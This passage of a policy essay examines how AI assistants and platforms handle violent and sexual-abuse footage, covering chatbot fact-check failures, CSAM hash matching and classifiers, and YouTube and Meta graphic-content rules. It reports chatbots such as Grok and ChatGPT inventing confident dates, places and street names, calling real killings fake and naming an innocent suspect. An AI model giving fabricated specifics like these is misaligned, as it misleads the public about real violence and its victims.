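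Because wording matters, a user who asks "Does he get murdered?" may be refused more often than one who asks "What happens here?", though both want the same information. The V-DEAL questions don't directly test this pair, but a developer easily could.

### Errors of seeing, retrieval and authenticity

Assistants can make three kinds of error with violent video. In an error of seeing, the model misreads the images or never receives them. In an error of retrieval, it attaches the wrong place, date, name or report to the images. For example, it may describe a fire accurately but put it in the wrong country. In an error of authenticity, it mistakes real footage for fake or fake footage for real. Giving the model more frames helps with errors of seeing but does little for the other two.

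Grok made errors of both retrieval and authenticity about the 2026 fire near Glasgow Central Station. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that someone had posted video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. When asked about the video, Grok replied that it showed firefighters at a Tel Aviv building. The description was correct except for the city, which was also in the caption. When another user asked about a genuine photo of the fire, Grok repeatedly responded that it was AI-generated.

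Full Fact settled both questions by looking beyond the images, since studying the flames more closely wouldn't have helped. It matched the video to a copy from a media company that the BBC had also used, and it traced the photo to a particular street near the station. An assistant with a search tool could attempt the same checks.

ChatGPT's answer about the same Glasgow video was more dangerous because it was so specific. Full Fact tested several chatbots and found that ChatGPT matched the clip to an Israeli news outlet, an exact date in October 2024 and a named street in Tel Aviv. A reader would reasonably take such details as evidence that somebody had checked. An assistant should give a street and a date only if it can link to the page they came from.

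Grok made other kinds of error in its replies about Charlie Kirk's killing. It treated real footage as fake when it called the video a "meme edit". It told a user that Kirk would survive, which the clip couldn't support because it didn't show what happened to him in hospital. It also named an innocent man as the suspect, either through a retrieval error or by making it up.

Grok's claim that the Bondi Beach clip showed someone climbing a palm tree is harder to explain. Grok may have misread the images, or it may have repeated a description of another video and barely used the images. Only xAI's records could show which, and the two errors need different fixes.

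In tests published in August 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing their own article, then again afterwards. Full Fact's list of 39 errors has 33 entries from before publication, some involving several models. In 16 of these, a model mistook something fake, edited or fictional for real. In ten, it gave the wrong place, date or event for a genuine video or picture. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The remaining six concerned written claims.

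Fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, so their tests offer many chances to call a fake real and few to call real footage fake. Those 16 errors therefore don't show that the models are too trusting. An assistant that called everything fake would have avoided most of them, but it would have been useless for footage of actual killings.

Several entries involve war or violence. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet being shot down for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok and one Gemini model took a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral to be real. Two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of people throwing objects at police vehicles showed Belfast after a knife attack.

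Some answers were so far off that the model may not have received the image. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. OpenAI's objection about links would explain such answers.

Screenshots are no safer. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches with stills from misleading videos, including clips supposedly from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. For at least ten of the clips, Google's AI summaries gave false or misleading information. A still has no sound or movement, and a search for similar pictures can easily return the same false caption that prompted the question.

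All this fits the results from HarmVideoBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on questions about visible evidence but 65.8% on questions that needed outside knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained a small open model on the benchmark's own examples, which raised its score on the outside-knowledge questions from 48.1% to 64.8%. Retrieving context when a question needed it helped further, raising the score to 70.1%. However, that context came from the same training examples, and an assistant asked about a shooting that happened that morning has no such collection to search.

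### What to say while an event is unfolding

Full Fact's second round of questions, asked after the fact checks came out, showed how much assistants depend on other people's work. Every model that had accepted the fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected its answer. On other claims, some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the real market fire AI-generated, and Grok added a new false claim about New York's mayor while correcting an earlier one.

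An assistant may find only the rumour if nobody has published a fact-check yet. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that people turned to chatbots for verification during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and encountered more falsehoods. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims from June 2025, including claims about the Israel–Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. Of 330 responses, 28% repeated the falsehood, 12% gave no answer and 60% refuted it.

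Refusing less has made chatbots both more useful and more often wrong. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to web access and to companies' decisions to let chatbots answer more questions. According to NewsGuard figures reported by The Decoder, the share of non-answers from ten chatbots fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. If the rest were refutations, those rose from 51% to 65%, which means a little over half of the earlier non-answers were replaced by false answers and the rest by correct ones.

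More recent results are better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots also passed on such stories uncritically less often than search engines did, though AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used written questions about known falsehoods. A clip filmed 20 minutes ago is a harder test because there may be no reliable information about it yet.

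Going back to blanket refusal would prevent correct answers as well as false ones. A better policy is to describe what the video shows and say exactly what remains unknown. An hour after the Kirk shooting, an assistant could have written: "A man is speaking when a bullet hits him in the neck. The wound looks very serious. I haven't found a reliable report on his condition, and the clip doesn't show who fired." This answer states plainly that he was shot, and it would still have been accurate that evening.

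The assistant should say how much of the video it saw when the gaps could change the answer. "I don't see anyone hurt, but I only looked at one image every ten seconds" is useful to the woman asking about her brother's street. The same warning on a description of a ten-minute speech would be clutter, and people soon stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. The developer has to supply this information, since a model can't reliably detect how many frames it didn't get. If the assistant can look again at a higher frame rate, it should do that before offering a disclaimer.

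The assistant should also distinguish what the clip shows from what the caption claims. If a post is captioned "Tel Aviv" and the images show a burning building, the assistant can say that the video shows a large fire and that the location comes from the post. If it finds a report confirming the location, it should name the report and say when it was published, because reports on breaking news can go out of date in an hour. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a ten-week test of chatbots on 22 written questions, found that models sometimes presented outdated information as current.

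Assistants should be most cautious when judging whether a clip is authentic. Compression can cause a strange shadow or a blurred hand, and a convincing fake may have neither. Unless the assistant has found an original upload, a matching recording from another angle or a careful check by someone else, it should say that it can't confirm whether the clip is real or fake. It should add that a lack of reports doesn't mean the clip is fake, because real killings often have no reliable report in the first hour.

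An answer on X stays up after the facts have changed, and people may read it the next day. If it includes a time ("as of 3 p.m., I've found no official statement"), readers can tell how old it is. If the assistant later finds that it called a real killing a fake, the developer should have it post a correction under the original reply without waiting for someone to ask again.

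## Sexual abuse footage and automatic matching

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the one kind of footage that should never reach the model that writes the answers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people upload it to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description. Such a description is itself sexual content about a child, whereas a sober description of a killing does less harm than the footage. The company processing the file is also handling material that is illegal to possess. Developers therefore try to stop these files at upload, mainly through hash matching, which platforms also use for terrorist material.

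### From fingerprint to report

Hash matching for images relies on perceptual hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change only a little when the image changes a little. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole fingerprint. A well-documented perceptual hash is PDQ, a Meta algorithm that turns a photo into a string of 256 ones and zeros.

According to a PDQ package on pkg.go.dev, a directory of code, the software shrinks the image to at most 512 pixels a side, converts it to shades of grey, then smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then treats the picture as a mixture of light-and-dark wave patterns and measures the strength of the 256 broadest ones. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

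The software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions where they differ. PDQ's documentation recommends treating 31 or fewer differences, about 12% of the positions, as a match.

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an explainer from the British communications regulator, uses a simpler fingerprint of 25 digits, each based on whether part of the picture is brighter or darker than average. The first row below is Ofcom's example, and the other two are invented. The threshold here is 3, which is 12 per cent of 25.

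| Picture | Fingerprint | Differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | | |
| Recompressed copy | 01000 01110 01010 01101 11011 | 2 | Match |
| Unrelated image | 11010 00111 10010 01000 01101 | 13 | No match |

Unrelated pictures usually differ at about half the positions, or 128 for PDQ. If the digits were as random as coin tosses, the chance of two unrelated pictures differing at 31 or fewer would be far below one in a trillion trillion. Real pictures aren't that random, and a nearly black frame has hardly any pattern to record, so PDQ also gives each image a quality score that lets software skip the lowest-scoring ones. Raising the threshold catches more of the heavily edited copies but also produces more false matches.

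For video, Meta's vPDQ algorithm counts the similar frames that two videos share. If someone hides a known 10-second clip in a 10-minute video and the software fingerprints one frame per second, the clip makes up less than 2% of the upload, but all ten of its fingerprinted frames match. The software should therefore measure the overlap as a share of the known clip. It should also work from the original file, because the frames selected for the model might not include any of the clip.

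A person should then review any match. When OpenAI's tools flag an upload, the company temporarily removes it and has a moderator review it. If the moderator decides the file is illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that passes such reports to the police through its CyberTipline.

The list of known files has to be accurate too. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies.

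Hash matching suits CSAM because people upload the same files repeatedly. Companies reported 26.3 million videos to NCMEC in 2025, and only 28% were unique. A file's fingerprint doesn't show why someone uploaded it, but this matters less with CSAM than with other footage, because an innocent reason doesn't make the file lawful to host. A clip of a killing, by contrast, might be news in one upload and propaganda in another, with the same fingerprint in both.

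### Finding new material

Hash matching can't find a file that nobody has listed. For new material, companies use classifiers, models that estimate whether an image shows abuse. Some developers train them on real abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that this approach can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. The combined method would probably also flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath, because it shows both nudity and a child.

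In November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM classifier developed with NCMEC's help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Reviewers at fal, one of the companies that tried it early, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That rate is good for sorting a review queue but much too low for closing accounts automatically, because reviewers did not confirm the other 28%.

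The classifier also misses abuse images of Black children much more often than those of other groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Other developers don't publish such figures, so their classifiers could be better or worse.

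Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when abuse is rare among uploads, so a person has to check its flags. In a made-up example, suppose 1 upload in 100,000 is CSAM, and a classifier catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 1 innocent upload in 10,000. Out of 10 million uploads, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

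A developer can't rely on the model's own refusals. OpenAI says American law makes it illegal to test a model with real or simulated CSAM, so it's hard to find out how often the model would refuse. A separate filter in front of the model is safer, and NCMEC or another body that can lawfully hold the material can help evaluate the filter.

### What the law requires

The US federal law 18 USC 2258A requires American companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. It doesn't require them to search, and using NCMEC's list is voluntary, so a company that doesn't search will have less to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent any in 2025.

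Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's codes under the Act recommend hash matching for large services and file-sharing sites where the risk is high enough. The Act also provides for platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a hosting company to alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages, but a temporary exemption, set to expire on April 3, 2026, allowed messaging services to scan voluntarily. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, describes a "new legal gap in Europe" that puts detection at risk in its *Trust and Safety Resources*. The exemption covered messages between people, so the gap probably matters less for files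 sent to an assistant.

### What AI companies have reported

| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Not given |

The 2024 figures come from a letter by OpenAI, and the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of reports grew 79-fold in the first year, but the amount of content grew only 23-fold, so OpenAI must have changed how it groups files into reports. OpenAI also says it may send several reports about the same user or file. More users and better detection would raise the totals too, so the totals don't measure how much more abuse material people are uploading.

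Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes 12,614 of its reports to hash matching, 2,018 to a classifier and 193 to other conduct such as grooming. About five in six reports therefore came from matching known files. The three counts add up to 254 fewer than the published total.

Many reports are of little use to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page counts more than 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025. That figure apparently excludes over a million reports from Amazon about possible CSAM in training data. In more than 200,000 of those 400,000 reports, NCMEC couldn't tell how the person had used the AI. Over half of xAI's reports that year lacked enough information to show where the offence happened, though xAI's reporting improved in early 2026.

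An assistant's developer could fill part of this gap by including the user's request in the report. Someone who uploads an abuse video and asks for a sexual story about it has shown what they want it for, while someone who asks "Is this illegal? My son was sent it" has probably just made a mistake out of fear. The developer has to report the file in both cases, but the police should know the difference. False positives make investigators waste resources on bogus leads, as The Washington Times (2026) observed in its coverage of a senator's complaints about poor reports.

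### When the system accuses the wrong person

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, who had photographed their young sons' genitals so that a doctor could assess an infection. Their phones copied the pictures to Google's servers. Google flagged the images, closed the men's accounts and reported them. The police cleared both fathers, but Google refused to restore the accounts. The San Francisco father lost years of email and photos, along with his phone number.

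The San Francisco father's photos were new, so hash matching didn't flag them. Human review didn't prevent the mistake either. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, but the reviewers didn't have the messages to the doctor that explained them.

Letting people explain themselves before a report goes out would be risky, because an abuser could use the warning to destroy evidence. But a company can report a file without permanently closing the account. It can suspend the account and preserve its contents until the police or an appeal has settled the matter. If Google had done that, the fathers would still have been investigated, but they could have got their accounts back afterwards.

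Companies have changed some of this since 2022. OpenAI now publishes error rates for its classifier, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says organisations must have a way to review flagged content before they can use the classifier. According to Newsroom America, when someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT also shows a warning and points the person to help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

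For uploads, OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was still to ban the account immediately. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, and in the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals. Those figures cover bans of every kind, so the number of people it wrongly accused over child safety is unknown. Both companies should publish that number for their own users.

The fathers' situation could easily arise with an assistant, since people show assistants their rashes. If a parent mentions a problem with a child's genitals, the assistant should suggest describing it in words or sending photos through the doctor's own system before the parent attaches anything. If a filter blocks a file, "I can't process this file" is a better message than an accusation, because some flags are wrong.

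### Talking to people about abuse

An assistant can block abuse footage and still let people talk about abuse. A survivor who writes about what happened to her as a child hasn't uploaded anything illegal, but she may use the same words as someone looking for abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, suggests blocking or refusing CSAM-related keywords. A filter that works on single words will sometimes shut out survivors. It would be better to use keywords only to flag messages for a second system, which would check the whole message before deciding whether to refuse.

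The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from even suggesting other ways to get sexual content involving minors, but its exception for non-graphic lessons and personal accounts of harm clearly covers a survivor's account. A lawyer's question about a client's abuse is neither a lesson nor the lawyer's own story, so a model that followed the wording closely might refuse to answer. Developers should state explicitly that the exception also covers people helping a victim.

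Suppose a mother finds a sexual video of her 13-year-old daughter on the girl's phone and asks whether she can upload it to find out what it shows. She needs a quick answer because uploading it could get her reported. The assistant could write: "Please don't upload or forward the video, even to me. Leave it on the phone and contact the police or NCMEC's CyberTipline. If your daughter is in danger now, call 911. I can help you write down what you found and when."

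The mother has probably already seen part of the video, and the assistant can help her by talking about what she saw. If she asks whether it counts as abuse, or what the police are likely to ask, the assistant can answer plainly. It shouldn't press her for sexual details, since the police can examine the recording themselves.

If the daughter herself asks, the OpenAI guide recommends services that help children get images taken down. NCMEC runs one called Take It Down, and Report Remove serves children in the UK. Take It Down creates a fingerprint of the image and gives it to participating platforms, which can use it to find and remove copies. In 2025, Take It Down received more than 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 images and videos.

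A lawyer shouldn't upload the recording either. In American criminal cases, federal law keeps such material in the custody of the government or the court, where the defence can inspect it. An assistant can still do a lot with the paperwork. If the police summary lists the recording's start time as 9:40 p.m. but the client's statement puts the abuse after midnight, the assistant can point out the conflict without adding any sexual detail.

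### Sexual assault on adults

YouTube may remove footage of a violent sexual assault even when it has educational or documentary context, and the rule covers still images and sound as well as video. That makes sense for a host, because each new viewing exposes the victim again, even if a narrator explains the footage.

An assistant shouldn't copy this rule. American law doesn't generally ban possessing footage of an assault on an adult, and a plain description doesn't show the victim to anyone. Refusing to describe the footage can also force the victim to watch it. A woman might receive a video of a night she can't remember and want to know what happened without seeing it. The assistant could tell her: "The video shows a man having sex with a woman who appears to be unconscious. She doesn't speak or move in the parts I could see. I can tell you more, or help you find support or report it."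 If she wants more, the assistant can give times, words and actions as plainly as a police report would.

The assistant should not guess whether someone consented, because a recording may start late or leave out what was said beforehand. It can report that "she says no twice and he continues," but it should leave out guesses such as "she seems to go along with it," which could do serious damage in court.

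The person asking could also be the attacker, or someone who enjoys such videos. A plain account gives them little they don't already have, so the assistant can answer everyone the same way. It should refuse to make the account erotic or to add sexual detail that the footage doesn't show. If the person in the video might be under 18, the assistant should stop describing it and the developer should have a trained reviewer look at the file. Some adult survivors who look young will be refused, so the assistant should still offer them help through conversation.

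Intimate videos shared without consent raise another problem, because the images may show no sign that anything is wrong. In the United States, the Take It Down Act (2025), which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, including realistic AI-made ones. After a valid request from the person shown, platforms have 48 hours to remove the images and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The removal rules apply to services that host users' posts, so they would cover X but probably not a private chat with an assistant.

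An assistant can help someone write the request. The request has to include the video's location, a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent to its publication, a signature, and contact details. None of this requires a description of the video, so the person doesn't have to upload it or watch it again.

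## How platforms grade violence and when context allows it

Unlike child abuse material, most footage of real violence is legal to post, and people post it for very different reasons. Platforms therefore look at both what a video shows and how the uploader presents it. YouTube says its reviewers first decide whether the footage breaks a rule, then whether its context justifies an exception, and then whether to restrict it to adults.

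### A robbery on YouTube

YouTube bans footage of robberies and physical attacks if the uploader intends to shock or disgust viewers. Reviewers can't know what an uploader intended, so they rely on signs such as the title. YouTube's examples of banned videos include one-sided assaults with titles like "Watch this guy get beat-up!" and footage of violent robberies with no explanation. So if someone posts security footage of robbers beating a shop owner and doesn't explain it, they have probably broken the rule, whatever they intended.

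A few of the bans don't mention intent. They cover fights involving minors and footage of corpses with massive injuries, such as severed limbs.

If the footage breaks a rule, the reviewer looks for context. YouTube's help page on EDSA exceptions lists three kinds that usually help. An uploader can give the basic facts, condemn or contradict what someone in the video says, or tell viewers not to imitate what they see. For the robbery, the basic facts would be where, when and how it happened, and why the uploader is posting it. A laughing emoji over the same images makes an exception less likely.

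The reviewer also checks where the context appears. For graphic violence, YouTube wants it in the images or sound, such as on-screen text or narration, because viewers are most likely to take it in there, even when another website embeds the video. Narration also stays with the clip when someone downloads it and reposts it under a new title. YouTube may ignore explanations in comments and tags, which viewers don't always see. YouTube explained in an earlier post that news broadcasts don't get an automatic exception either. The video itself has to make the documentary purpose clear.

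YouTube is more lenient with footage of wars, civil unrest, humanitarian crises and natural disasters, for which it also accepts context in the title or description. Elsewhere in its policy, it calls a title or description "insufficient" for educational content with graphic violence. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the first describes a separate public-interest exception that is easier to meet. If so, a phone clip of a bombed street with the date and place in the description is more likely to be allowed than the robbery footage with an equally careful description.

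Finally, YouTube decides whether to restrict the video to adults. It may remove a clip of people injured in a road accident but age-restrict the same clip inside a news report. YouTube considers:

- whether gore is the focus of the video
- how long the violent images or sounds last
- whether the uploader has blurred or masked them
- whether the title, description or tags show an intent to shock
- whether viewers can tell that the violence is fictional
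- whether it belongs to a religious or cultural practice, or to ordinary hunting or food preparation

YouTube uses the same list when it decides whether to remove a video, but it doesn't publish weights or limits. A ten-minute documentary with six blurred seconds of the beating is more likely to stay up than a 20-second clip that shows only the beating, even though the owner's injuries are the same in both.

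### "Do not allow" and "may not allow"

In April 2024, YouTube told uploaders that "we do not allow" two kinds of footage, even with educational or documentary context: violent physical sexual assault, and attacker-filmed footage of a deadly or major violent event with weapons, violence or injured victims visible or audible. By June 2026, YouTube had changed the wording to "we may not allow".

The new wording is weak evidence that YouTube's reviewers now allow footage such as ten seconds of a killer's own recording in a documentary. Read literally, it would allow this, but YouTube seems to be avoiding promises about its own conduct. It made the same edit to its penalty for a third strike, changing "will be terminated" to "may be". The EDSA page also lists CSAM among content that "may not" get an exception, even though YouTube can't lawfully make one for it.

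Other edits made a clearer difference. In 2024, YouTube's list of footage banned when posted to shock included natural disasters, the aftermath of war, and protests or riots. YouTube has since removed all of these from the list, though its general ban on gore meant to shock still applies. The 2024 policy gave warzone footage as an example of public-interest content that YouTube might age-restrict. Now YouTube may also leave such footage open to everyone. A video of police firing on a crowd should be easier to keep on YouTube than it was two years ago.

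In December 2025 YouTube also spelled out its exceptions in other policies, including those on nudity, child safety, suicide, hate speech and misinformation. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. YouTube added public-interest examples such as parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions. Its violence policy now includes them too. These examples would support an exception for a recording of a hearing where a senator plays footage of a shooting, but they do little for the person who filmed the shooting.

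YouTube may have loosened its enforcement before it changed its published policy. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told moderators the previous December to leave up public-interest videos if no more than half of the content broke the rules, up from a quarter. This limit quantifies the "focus" factor, but the reported examples were mostly about political and medical claims, so the effect on graphic footage is unclear.

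### Meta grades by injury

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays more attention to the visible injury and less to the uploader's explanation. The June 2026 version of its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy sorts footage of people roughly as follows.

| Meta's response | What the footage shows |
|---|---|
| Remove | Videos outside medical settings of dismemberment, exposed organs, bones or muscle, burning or charred people, or throat-slitting; live streams of executions |
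| Warning screen, adults only | Still images of those injuries, and videos of them in medical settings; violent deaths; brutality against people under restraint |
| Adults only | Dead bodies without signs of violence; injured patients in pain; severe vehicle crashes |

Meta may leave up a video of a man being shot dead behind a warning screen, but it removes a video in which a bomb has exposed a man's bones. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023) gives three reasons for banning the most graphic videos: to protect the dignity of the people shown, to avoid making violence seem normal, and to spare viewers psychological trauma.

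Meta also removes "sadistic remarks", captions or comments that express pleasure at someone's suffering. A relative can have Meta take down footage of a violent death once a source such as a death certificate or media report confirms the death. YouTube's violence policy doesn't give families this right. In the introduction to its rules, Meta promises to leave room for people to condemn abuses or raise awareness of them, but its ban on the most graphic videos has no exception for these purposes, which has caused a lot of trouble.

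TikTok's summary of its rule is much vaguer. ConductAtlas records that in March 2026 TikTok banned "extremely graphic, violent, or disturbing content", especially when it could distress viewers. TikTok (2024) had separate rules for showing violence and promoting it. Its exceptions resemble YouTube's. TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024), in force until September 2025, listed documentary, educational, medical and scientific, artistic and satirical content, plus counterspeech (content that argues against hatred or extremism). According to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), TikTok scheduled another revision for September 24, 2026, so the wording may have changed again.

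### Sudan, Gaza and the missing exception

The Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, has tested the company's exceptions more publicly than anyone else. The day after the military coup in Sudan in October 2021, a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. The caption called on people not to trust the military. Meta removed the post. Three days after it went up, Meta decided it was newsworthy, but because of an internal mix-up didn't restore it until nearly five weeks later.

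In *Sudan graphic video*, the Oversight Board agreed that the post belonged on Facebook behind a warning screen. It found that the removal had followed Meta's written rules, which banned videos of dismemberment whatever their purpose. Meta had restored the post under its newsworthiness allowance, a general exception that only specialist staff can grant. Meta recorded 17 such allowances for graphic content in the year to March 2022, compared with 90.7 million removals in the first nine months of 2021. If removals continued at that pace, Meta granted about one allowance for every seven million. Most of the removed posts probably had no claim to an exception, but 17 is still far too few for a year of wars and coups.

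The Board recommended an explicit exception for videos that document human rights abuses. Meta considered it but chose to keep removing the most graphic videos by default. It makes exceptions only when a case reaches its specialists, which will happen for few people who post from a war.

In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza after a strike there, with a caption that blamed the Israeli army. The video showed dead or injured people, including a child with a severe head injury. Meta's software removed it, then rejected the user's appeal because a classifier had rated the video as highly likely to break the rules. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta reviewed the video again and couldn't tell whether any internal organs were visible.

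Meta had made such mistakes more likely after the Hamas attacks of October 7 by lowering the score at which its classifiers remove content from Israel and Gaza. This caught more legitimate footage along with more banned footage. In *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024), the Oversight Board ruled that the post should stay up for adults behind a warning screen. It reasoned that this would be right even if organs had been visible, because the caption condemned the violence and the public interest was very high. It also objected that Meta had stopped recommending the restored video to adults.

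The Board's cases also form a rough scale of how graphic footage is. One photo, at the mild end, shows a body lying far from the camera, with no visible face and no clear sign of violence, and the Board wanted no warning screen for it. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Board placed the church footage higher because it showed victims' faces, and called the Sudan video "significantly more graphic" still. Distance, faces and visible wounds are easier to judge consistently than whether something is "shocking".

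### The same mistakes in 2025 and 2026

In *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), the Oversight Board reviewed four posts that Meta had wrongly removed in August and September 2025. Two showed people burned in a gas explosion in Mexico City. In the third, a Ukrainian news organisation reported on a soldier who, with his throat cut, had crawled for five days to escape captivity. In the fourth, a dermatology teacher in Brazil showed someone peeling skin from their hand.

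All four users had good reasons to post, but Meta's explanations for restoring the posts didn't depend on those reasons. Meta found no blistering or weeping fluid on the burns in the first Mexican video, and the picture in the second darkened before the injuries became clear. It saw no muscle or bone in the Brazilian video. It allowed the Ukrainian video with a warning screen because the slit throat appeared in a still image. If the news organisation had used moving footage of the same wound, Meta's rule would have required removal unless a specialist intervened.

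In February 2026, two users posted videos of dead and severely injured people in Iran, after the authorities had violently suppressed protests and cut off the internet. One user said they were a journalist. The other wanted to help people find relatives' bodies in the morgues of Mashhad. Meta removed both videos and restored them only after the Oversight Board took an interest. In *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), the Board pointed out that such posts are most valuable in the first hours and days, so restoring the videos later did little for families who needed them in February.

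Human reviewers make these mistakes too. In August 2026 the Oversight Board, in *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026), overturned the removal of two videos of sexual harassment on public transport, one from India and one from Brazil. In the Indian video, according to Meta's page on the case, a woman films a man trying to grope her and confronts him. The caption praises her. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*, several reviewers had assessed each video, and neither video identified the victim. The Board encouraged Meta to widen an exception that covered only "non-consensual touching".

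### Prisoners, hostages and dignity

A warning screen protects viewers but does little for a captive whose face is still visible to everyone who clicks through. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity". In its commentary on the convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers public exposure humiliating even if nobody insults the prisoner, but it allows disclosure when there is a compelling public interest or when the prisoner's vital interest requires it.

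Meta bans posts that reveal a prisoner of war's name, identification number, face or location. In October 2022 a Facebook page that documents alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of soldiers pulling injured Armenians from rubble. Someone off camera swears at a wounded man and orders him to stand. Black squares cover the captors' faces, but the prisoners' faces are visible.

In *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), the Oversight Board supported Meta's decision to leave the post up as newsworthy, with a warning screen. The video documented possible war crimes and proved that some of the men were alive. Meta had no evidence that such videos were making captors in this conflict treat prisoners worse, and it had seen international organisations use them to pressure Azerbaijan.

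IFHV, a law institute at Ruhr University Bochum, argued in a submission that Meta should not have kept up a video that identified a prisoner, because no compelling public interest justified it. The black squares strengthen this objection, since the editor could have covered the prisoners' faces too and the public would still have learned how the soldiers treated them. But relatives searching for a missing man needed to see his face. Meta could perhaps have protected the prisoners and helped their families by blurring the public copy and letting the Red Cross show the original to families.

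In a different case, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave up a video of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, detaining someone in a military vehicle, and criticised Meta for not removing it quickly enough. The post exposed a prisoner and supported the captors, whom Meta had designated as a dangerous organisation, whereas the Armenian post condemned the captors in that case.

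The decision in the hostage case depended on what the families wanted. In a video from October 7, 2023, a woman on the back of a motorbike begs her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta automatically removed copies under a rule against showing the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even in posts condemning the attack. Then relatives, including this woman's family, began sharing the footage to campaign for the hostages' release. On about October 20, Meta began to allow it with a warning screen, but only from accounts in a programme that gives selected users extra review. Meta extended this to all accounts on November 16 but didn't announce the change until December 5.

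In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board approved of both Meta's initial ban and the later exception. In the first week, Hamas was broadcasting videos of hostages, and people feared it would livestream executions. Once the hostages' families went public, the ban hindered the people it was meant to protect, and Meta took too long to react.

An assistant that transcribes a video can expose a captive even without showing a face, because captors often film prisoners stating their names, units and home towns, and a transcript makes those details searchable. In a public reply on X, an assistant should leave them out unless the family or a reliable news report has already published them. It could write: "Soldiers pull an injured man from rubble while someone off camera swears at him. He gives his name, which I've left out because he appears to be a prisoner."

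If a woman privately uploads the file and asks whether the man gives his name, the assistant should tell her. She may be his mother or she may be deaf, and the name is already in her file. Matching his face to a name is different, because that would reveal something the video doesn't contain. The assistant should also answer questions about visible details of the dead. Someone searching the footage from Mashhad for a brother could ask whether any of the bodies has a green jacket or a tattoo on the left arm, and a plain answer might spare him from looking at all of them.

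### Where enforcement breaks down

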